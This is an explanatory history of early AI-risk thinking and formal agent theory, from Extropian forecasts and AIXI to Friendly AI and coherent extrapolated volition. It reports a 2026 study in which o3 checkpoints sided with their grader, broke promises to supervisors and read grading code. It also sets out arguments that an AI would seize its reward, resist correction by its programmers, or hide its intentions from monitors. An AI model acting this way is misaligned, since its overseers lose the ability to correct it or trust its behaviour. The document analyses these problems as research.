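Hanson was sceptical of a sudden leap, but he did not expect growth to stay slow. In June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) distinguished two kinds of economic growth. In the familiar, slow kind, people's preference for spending now limits investment. In the fast kind, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits it. Past trends suggested a switch to fast growth in about 150 years. Hanson argued that a new technology could bring the switch sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment.

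He had already described a candidate in *Extropy* (1994). An upload is a copy of a human mind in a computer, made by scanning a brain and simulating it. Hanson compared most visions of the future to fog, and this one to a crack of dawn, because its consequences seemed sharp whatever happened before it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers learn to scan and simulate a brain before anyone understands intelligence well enough to program it. They need to know how the parts behave, but not how the whole thing thinks.
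2. An upload can do any desk job that the original person could do.
3. Anyone with a suitable computer can copy the upload, skills included, without 20 years of childhood and school.
4. As long as an upload earns more than its computer costs to buy and run, somebody can profit by making another copy.
5. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls until it roughly equals the cost of one more copy.

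In an invented example, an accountant earns $60,000 a year and a computer able to run an upload of her costs $6,000 a year. The first copies each bring in a surplus of $54,000 a year, so owners keep adding copies until accountancy pays about $6,000. If computers become cheaper, the wage falls further. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on such terms, it would do little to keep wages up, because a few willing ones could fill the market.

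Ordinary workers could not live on that wage, but people who owned shares or land could become rich, because the economy would grow about as fast as factories could make computers to run more workers. Thomas Malthus had made a similar argument about human populations around 1800. It proved wrong in industrial countries, where incomes rose partly because production grew faster than the population, but software can be copied much faster than a population can grow.

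Step 5 could fail if a government restricted copying or if demand for the work grew as fast as the supply. Wages would also hold up in any job where customers insisted on a human. Step 1 has held up least well. Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that uploading one person would take a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, might come around 2040, and was ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, but engineers have built AI systems that can do many office tasks. Steps 3 to 5 do not depend on where the copied worker came from, so they apply equally to an AI model that can do a whole job.

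### Forecasts and their results

Extropians liked to put dates on their predictions. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five other members estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids, neither of which has happened.

Some members worried about the habit of making forecasts. *PREDICTION*, a post of December 1996, reviewed an earlier writer's forecasts, including one that by 1970 a digital computer might have as many circuits as the human brain. It called the writer's figure of four billion circuits in the brain pure guesswork, and pointed out that there were still no human-level AI systems. In 2001 a member named Randy Smith asked for someone to collect the list's own failed predictions, because he had tried and found the archive's search tool too slow. GBurch1 (2001) quoted the request, and had written down his own predictions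 three years earlier.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seven Extropians, 1995: dates for indefinite lifespans and asteroid-eating machines | Neither exists |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: singularity in 2005, as a "target date" | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: superhuman AI within five years, given brain-scale computing and a Manhattan Project | Too optimistic; companies have spent more than that project cost, over a longer period |
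| Vinge, 1998: biological methods in large systems within 10 to 15 years, if a singularity is coming | Neural networks took over from 2012 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: uploading much harder than AI | Right so far |
| Hanson, 1998: fast economic growth in about 150 years | Still open |

The members predicted the order in which technologies would arrive, and the kind of method that would work, more accurately than they predicted dates. The sample is small, though, and over-represents people who later became well known.

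### Should people welcome their successors?

Moravec's *Mind Children* had presented intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit human culture and then seek their own fortunes while biological people faded away like aged parents. He did not regard this as a catastrophe. Vinge mentioned a gentler scenario of Moravec's, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails everywhere else.

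In his comment for the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He assumed that moral questions have true answers, and he thought superintelligent minds would be better than people at finding those answers and more likely to act on them. So if they exterminated humanity, he thought, they would have reasons that anyone who became equally intelligent would accept.

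Yudkowsky acknowledged that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality is not a matter of truth. He also opposed giving an AI fixed goals, because the words might change their meaning. An order to serve humans, for example, is useless if "humans" can come to mean robots. Williamson's story had depended on a similar gap between words and intentions. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should give an AI no arbitrary goals and let it work out by logic what was worth doing.

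In the same set of comments, Bostrom rejected the assumption behind this, that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt against its goal and choose a worthier one. He wrote that this was at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that. Barring a serious mistake, he thought, it would have the values of its creators. On this view, the question about successors had no general answer, because it depended on what the successors wanted. Yudkowsky reached much the same opinion within a few years.

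Other Extropians rejected the choice between people and machines. Max More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, as the principle of self-transformation recommended. Chislenko advised people to see themselves as processes rather than fixed things, though he admitted that change on this scale could look like "death forward". Vinge found Yudkowsky's enthusiasm appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies had told their followers that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. He also imagined two countries racing to build military superintelligence and taking greater risks as the race neared its end, which he thought might cause human extinction.

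The novelist Charles Stross, who had followed the list, addressed the question of successors in *Accelerando* (2005), a novel about three generations of a family living through a singularity. Its uploads and self-running companies start as business opportunities, but their descendants eventually dismantle the inner planets to make computers and have little interest in the people who still live there.

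Former members now disagree sharply about AI. In January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More debated it online, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported the debate from an openly pro-AI point of view. Yudkowsky, once the most eager of them, now held that building a superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More answered that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, and that AGI might prevent it. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the near-perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded. "We're all good people", Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." The former list member who interviewed More for Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* had once thought the group's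 timelines unrealistic, but recent AI had made him far more optimistic.

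## Mathematical theories of an ideal agent, 1964 to 2011

While the Extropians argued about superhuman minds without an exact definition of intelligence, a handful of mathematicians and computer scientists were working on one. They asked what a perfect learner would do with unlimited computing power, and put off the question of how to build one.

### Solomonoff's theory of prediction

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist who had attended the Dartmouth summer meeting, published *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* in 1964. It deals with one problem, how to predict the next symbol in a string. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, treats computer programs as possible explanations of the data.

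1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. This is the reference machine.
2. Find every program whose output begins with the data so far. Each of these programs is a hypothesis.
3. Give each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit.
4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the programs that output it. The larger a symbol's share of the total, the more probable it is.
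5. When the next symbol arrives, discard every program that got it wrong, and repeat.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the 10-bit program's probability falls to 0 despite its larger weight, and the 15-bit program's rises to 1. In the full theory, infinitely many longer programs also fit the data, and some of those would still fit after the 1.

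The method keeps every explanation that fits but favours short ones, a version of Occam's razor. Its total prediction error is also limited. If the gap between the predicted and true probabilities is squared at each step, the expected sum of these squares over all steps is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected sum is at most about 693, even over infinitely many predictions, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The result assumes only that a computer could simulate the process. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves a form of it that also covers agents.

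### An institute in Lugano

Most of the later work came from IDSIA, a small AI institute in and around Lugano, Switzerland. The Italian businessman Angelo Dalle Molle founded it in 1988. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who had long been interested in self-improving programs, became a director in 1995. A Swiss research grant to Schmidhuber paid for Marcus Hutter's work there from 2000. Shane Legg wrote his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Hutter.

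IDSIA also produced some of the best deep learning of its time, though this work did not depend on the institute's abstract theory of general intelligence. In 1997, Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM, a neural network with a long-lasting memory, which companies later used for speech recognition and translation. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, an IDSIA team won a contest in recognising traffic signs with a neural network that made fewer errors than the human testers.

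### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000 Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, by adding actions and rewards. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward (a number), and the cycle repeats. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, an arrangement that computer scientists call reinforcement learning. A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) lists accounts of AIXI that run to 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages, but the rule for choosing an action fits on one line:

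aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₜ | The agent's action at step t |
| oₜ, rₜ | The observation and the reward that follow it |
| m | How many further steps the agent plans ahead |
| [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] | The total reward in one possible future |
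| U | The reference machine |
| q | A program, which serves as one hypothesis about the environment |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ | Add up over all the possibilities in the brackets that follow |
| max | Assume that the agent will take the best action at that later step |
| arg max | Choose the action that gives the highest result |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible complete future, it adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce both the agent's past and that future, then multiplies the sum by the future's total reward. It uses these results to select the action with the highest value, allowing for good choices later on.

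Suppose the 10-bit and the 15-bit program are again the only hypotheses left, and the agent can press one of two buttons, once. The 10-bit program outputs a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The 15-bit program outputs 0 for the left and 50 for the right. The expected reward is 32/33 × 1, or about 0.97, for the left button and 1/33 × 50, or about 1.5, for the right. AIXI presses the right button, although it will probably get nothing. If it could press more than once, the first press would also show which program was correct, and the formula would include the value of using that information later. AIXI therefore explores whenever the expected gain is greater than the reward it expects to give up, without a separate rule for curiosity.

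### Why no computer can run it, and what came closest

To use the formula, a computer would have to determine which programs reproduce the agent's history. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. As a computer ran more programs for longer, its weights would approach the right values, but it could never determine how close they were. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, a paper of 2010, calls this the main difficulty. It also quotes Hutter's reason for defining AIXI even though nobody can build it, which was that it can serve as a "gold standard" for AGI research.

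Planning also takes a lot of computation. One of Veness and colleagues' tests was a small maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations at each step, planning 8 steps ahead involves 64⁸ sequences, or about 281 trillion, before counting different rewards.

Veness and colleagues, who included Hutter, replaced both parts with methods a computer could run. For planning, their agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more effort on the promising ones. For learning, it replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of rules, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It combined these rules, still giving more weight to shorter ones.

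They tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules, so it had to learn what to do from experience. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door, gains 10 if it finds the gold, and loses 1 each time it listens for the tiger. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Not counting the points lost by listening, an agent that listens once and then opens the other door loses 6.5 points on average. If it listens twice and gets the same answer both times, opening the other door gains about 6.7 on average.

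Given enough practice and search, the agent came close to the best possible score on eight of the nine problems. It needed 2,500 cycles of experience and 500 sampled futures per move for the cheese maze, 500,000 cycles for noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and five million cycles for a three-card version of poker. The best possible score is unknown for the ninth problem, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings.

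The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs on every problem where the researchers could compare them. That was an achievement for a single program that started with no knowledge of the games. But the games were tiny, and the class of rules that made learning fast excluded most of what makes Solomonoff's theory universal. Researchers were still trying to widen that class when *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) added a way for programmers to supply background knowledge. Today's strongest AI systems use neural networks instead.

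### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define intelligence itself. In words, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give it, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. A perfect result in one 10-bit environment counts as much as perfect results in 32 15-bit environments. The definition does not refer to people, so in principle it applies equally to a person, a chess program or a thermostat. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted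 sum.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the score measures what matters for control, because if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the higher score will usually get its way. This is more reliable when the difference in scores is large, since an agent could get a high score across millions of simple games and still lose in the one environment where the conflict happens.

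Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by testing agents on large numbers of random programs in a very simple programming language. They argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build general AI cannot reliably measure progress.

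*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula's weights. The objection is reasonable. People often prefer the simpler of two theories, but it does not follow that success in a 10-bit environment should count 32 times as much as success in a 15-bit one.

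### The Gödel machine

Unlike AIXI, which never changes its own rule, the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber described in 2003 can rewrite any part of itself. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a quantity to maximise, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment. While the problem solver works, a second part of the program searches for a proof that replacing some of the code now would bring a higher expected value of that quantity than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, it makes the change. The search procedure is part of the code, so the machine can replace that too.

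Because the machine must prove that making a change now is more useful than waiting for a better one, Schmidhuber could argue that it never gets stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This account of self-improvement is far more exact than Good's, in which a machine designs a better machine. But it does not show that the gains stay large from one generation to the next, a premise missing from Good's argument. The proofs establish that every change is worth making, given the axioms, but set no limit on how long the machine may have to search for the next proof.

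The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove. It also has trouble with successors that reason as powerfully as it does, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound. Everitt and colleagues describe later work that avoids such obstacles by giving an agent probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

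Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in any useful way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, borrowed the name but dropped the proofs. Its coding agent edits its own code, tests the result on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions that work. Its success rate on one standard set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. Testing made self-improvement practical, but without the certainty that Schmidhuber's design was meant to provide.

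### The choice of machine and the agent outside the world

All these theories measure simplicity by the length of a program, which depends on the choice of reference machine. A different machine might need 15 bits for the rule that took 10 and 10 bits for the one that took 15, which would reverse the odds. The standard reply is that the choice can change the weights only by a fixed factor, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. That factor can still be very large, since a 1,000-bit translation program allows a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000.

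The choice of reference machine matters less to a predictor as data accumulate, because wrong hypotheses are ruled out. The problem is worse for an agent, because its actions determine what data it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and his doctoral supervisor, Hutter, constructed reference machines that give a very short program to a world in which any departure from a particular routine, such as doing nothing, leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the routine and never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. They also showed that a suitable choice of machine can give almost any agent a universal intelligence score close to the maximum or the minimum. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a reference machine, and the theory does not specify which one to use.

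Critics also object that AIXI receives observations from the world and acts on it, but is not part of the world it reasons about. Everitt and colleagues call this unrealistic for a robot, which is made of the same material as everything around it. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its own computer will break, because under its formula it always goes on choosing actions to the end of its plan. Its hypotheses also cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI, since they are all computable and AIXI is not, so two AIXI agents in the same room could not fully model each other. Researchers have since extended the theory to agents that their environment runs, copies or modifies, but these versions are even further from being usable on a computer.

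Everitt and colleagues report a stranger objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that some of the short programs serving as hypotheses would reproduce the data by simulating entire worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If those inhabitants guessed that someone was using their world to make predictions, they might arrange events to influence that person's decisions. Everitt and colleagues find it unclear whether this would affect any practical system.

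### Seizing the reward

AIXI's designers would want its reward to measure something in the world, such as clean floors or games won, but the formula contains only the reward number. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring of IDSIA and the French researcher Laurent Orseau asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program this box to change everything it observes, including its rewards.

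A reward-seeking agent would set the box to deliver the maximum reward at every step, since no other action could bring more. After that, only interference could reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable assumptions it would behave like an agent whose sole task was to survive with its code intact. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that sought knowledge had no reason to use the box, because the box could not teach it anything new.

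The argument is sound for an agent defined as maximising reward, but companies do not build AI models that way. A training program adjusts a neural network so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. The network can learn to clean floors well without representing the reward or pursuing it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained models come to pursue reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model followed its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. These usually agree, so the researchers changed what the model believed about them. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents,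 such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
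|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended far more on the grader's apparent preferences. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the increase varied between tests. In another experiment, a smaller OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences.

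This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something theorists had described. It differs from the delusion box because the models mostly guessed what would score well and did it, although on some tests they also looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take over the reward process. Their experiments, which used coding tasks and models that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety, measured a weaker tendency.

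### From the Hutter Prize to prediction loss

The better a program predicts a text, the more it can compress it. A program that gives the next symbol a probability of one half can store it in 1 bit, while one that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits. Hutter thought that compressing human knowledge well would require something like understanding it. In 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, a fund of €50,000 for anyone who beat the record for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. By 2017 the winners had reduced the compressed size from about 18.3 megabytes to 15.3. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and the amount of text to a gigabyte.

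The winning programs remained specialised compressors. Large language models provided evidence that prediction can lead to much wider abilities, but the prize's rules effectively exclude them by limiting computing power and counting the size of the decompression program. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, reported in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that a DeepMind language model could compress the same gigabyte to 8.3% of its size, but the model itself took up more than 100 times as much space as the uncompressed text.

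In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pacing AI development by how well models predict. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The usual measure of success is the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that did the mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can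 monitor their models better.

There is little evidence that this descends directly from Solomonoff's theory. The relation between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, and speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in the 1970s. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an article by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers, does connect OpenAI's approach with Solomonoff induction. However, it describes the theory as a search for the shortest program that reproduces the data, whereas Solomonoff combined all such programs.

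Loss is also a flawed measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which test on different texts and divide them into tokens differently. Microsoft could give a comparable figure, 0.819, only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between loss and mathematical ability is causal, since everything about the models was improving at once. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

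In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's losses and a longer reply. Loss is an excellent research tool, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes, but it does not register what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. His figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, which compares loss with an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally:

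| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not capture such gains, but he thinks they come from drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. AIXI is similarly divided into a part that predicts and a part that uses the predictions to choose actions that earn reward, and without the second part even a perfect predictor would achieve nothing.

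Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards may teach models to chase scores. The o3 experiments make that a serious objection, because the later versions, which had been through more reinforcement learning, sided more with the grader. Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

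## The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, 2000 to 2009

Hutter's AIXI maximises whatever reward its designers choose. From 2000 on, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on what the goal of a superhuman machine should be. He had no degree or laboratory, and until shortly before then he had thought the choice of goal hardly mattered.

### Shock levels and a change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky drew up a scale of "future shock levels". He told the Extropians in October 2000 that a person's level depends on what no longer shocks them, not on what they know about or find exciting. Someone at level 2 can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", and level 4 covers superhuman intelligence. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, told readers that they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed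 boring and the higher ones flaky. The scale is a weak guide to truth because a person can also be calm about a prediction that is wrong.

By March 2000 Yudkowsky had a mailing list, SL4, for people who could discuss level 4 calmly. A member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians' list, and that a major topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually persuaded the member.

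Yudkowsky had recently believed something close to the opposite. In 1996, at 17, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in Hanson's 1998 debate he trusted superintelligent minds to find the true morality. In March 1999 he still wrote that, with enough superintelligence, he and another list member would reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". That August he imagined self-improving code loose on the internet, with access to a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory. He wrote that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", or at least that this was the idea. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he announced that he intended to spend his life bringing such a future about. He was in a hurry partly because he feared that nanotechnology would destroy humanity first.

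In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called it a huge blunder to have believed that every sufficiently clever mind reaches the same moral conclusions, so that its builders need only make it clever. He had made this mistake at 16 and did not admit it until he was 20, between September 1999 and September 2000. He then asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong on their first try. A self-modifying AI with a fixed goal would not let anyone change that goal, so an early mistake could become permanent, which is the core of the claim that such machines are dangerous by default.

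In May 2000, at a Foresight Institute gathering, Yudkowsky discussed founding an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and in July he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its director in 2011, wrote in 2012 that the three had discussed an organisation for AI safety. The institute's early projects suggest that building AI mattered at least as much. They included Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes a later shift in the mission, from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. Muehlhauser wrote after that shift, so his account of the founding may reflect the later purpose.

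### *Creating Friendly AI*

In September 2000 Yudkowsky began a short supplement to a longer paper on designing AI. When he announced it to the Extropians the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. The finished version is Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

In the book, Yudkowsky plans for a seed AI, an initial program designed to improve itself. He thought it would probably become superintelligent within weeks or hours and gain almost unlimited physical power. He also considered this the cautious assumption for design, arguing that a goal system that stays safe in a superintelligence should also be safe in a program that controls traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold. Similarly, a bridge's engineers should assume heavy lorries, even though a company forecasting its toll income should assume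 light traffic.

He divided an AI's goals into supergoals, which it values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only as means. If arriving at work is worth 10 to an AI, and getting into the car has an 80% chance of leading to that, then getting into the car is worth 8. If the car breaks down, getting into it loses its value and the AI drops the subgoal.

Supergoals are harder to correct. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers try to remove one because they have decided it was a mistake. If the AI lets them, its future self will pursue only two supergoals instead of all three. The AI judges that future to be worse by its present supergoals, so it stops the programmers.

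Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals, as it already is about its subgoals. The AI would treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside the program, which the program's current description might get wrong. He called this external reference semantics and compared it with two simpler designs.

| What the AI tries to achieve | Result |
|---|---|
| Whatever its memory stores under "Friendliness" | It can replace the entry with something easier and count that as success, a failure called wireheading |
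| A fixed description, such as "fulfil requests and respect people's wishes" | It protects the description, even from programmers who have found a mistake in it |
| The real thing that the description tries to capture | It treats the programmers' corrections as evidence about its goal |

Yudkowsky gave an example of how programmers could correct an AI. The AI assigns a 90% probability to some action being Friendly. It also estimates that the programmers would condemn the action about 90% of the time if it were unFriendly, and almost never if it were Friendly. Out of 100,000 such cases, they would condemn the action in 9,000 where it is unFriendly and 9 where it is Friendly. A single typed sentence of condemnation would therefore raise the AI's estimate that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9% (9,000 in 9,009).

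A series of imagined conversations shows what the design was meant to prevent. A programmer tells an AI to love its "mommy and daddy", and it sets out to turn the universe into copies of him. It refuses correction because that would mean fewer copies. The next version's goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. A third treats his words as evidence of what he really wants and accepts correction at once, but it has already transformed the American Midwest. The last one asks before acting, because a ten-second delay would do very little harm if it is right, while a mistake would do a great deal.

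The book also discusses an AI that hides its intentions. A "flight recorder" would store every input, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and look for thoughts about hiding something. Yudkowsky expected this to be too expensive for most projects. His cheaper version would continuously write the AI's thoughts, in readable form, to a record that the AI could not alter. This would work only if the wish to hide something appeared in the record, in a form people recognised, before the AI acted on it.

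Yudkowsky explained clearly why an AI would resist correction, and his explanation does not require the AI to be malicious. His remedy is less convincing. He admitted that it is circular, since the AI believes what the programmers tell it about Friendliness because they have told it that they are reliable. He considered this problem real but not fatal. The design also protects people only while the AI remains unsure. An AI that became confident in a wrong description of Friendliness, or decided that its programmers were poor judges, would again have a reason to ignore them. Yudkowsky also assumed that programmers would design the goal system themselves, whereas today's developers train neural networks, which contain no labelled list of supergoals to edit.

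### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

The 2001 book said much about how an AI should hold its goal and little about what the goal should be. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer, starting with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of all humanity. In outline:

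1. The AI models every living person, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.
3. It estimates how reliable each result is. A wish counts for less if the AI cannot predict it well, if it contradicts the person's other wishes, or if the person today could not understand it.
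4. It looks for wishes on which people agree, giving more weight to strong and settled ones.
5. It acts where the agreement is clear, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Elsewhere it leaves the choice open.
6. If humanity's volition would prefer a different procedure, or no such AI at all, the AI replaces itself or shuts down.

Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 mildly want to cut down a wood for a car park, 10 passionately want to keep it, and 30 do not care. Yudkowsky gave no formula. If a mild wish counts as 1 and a passionate one as 5, the car park wins by 60 to 50. However, 20 of its supporters want the trees gone only because they wrongly think the trees are diseased. If they knew the facts, they would no longer care, and the wood would win by 50 to 40, although the people who want to keep it would still be outnumbered four to one. Yudkowsky made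 the same point when he wrote that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

He preferred this to writing moral principles into the machine, as AI companies now do with written constitutions for their models. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI that followed ten rules would ignore everything the rules left out. Programmers in an earlier century would also have built in that century's moral mistakes.

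Yudkowsky thought his essay obsolete within two days because he had mixed up a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world. He decided that only the procedure belonged in the first AI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems, that the procedure is extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. On the second, Yudkowsky held that if the AI found no agreement, it should stop rather than invent one. He hoped for agreement because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. This is an empirical guess that nobody has been able to test.

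### Whose wishes, and whose consent

Everyone alive would count equally, including the programmers' enemies. To defend this, Yudkowsky imagined members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence and sincerely trying not to ruin the future. He could not usefully advise them to adopt his values, but he could advise them to consult all of humanity, and they would give him the same advice. The argument works only for people who already accept that they might be wrong. The procedure also leaves out animals, though later rounds could admit them.

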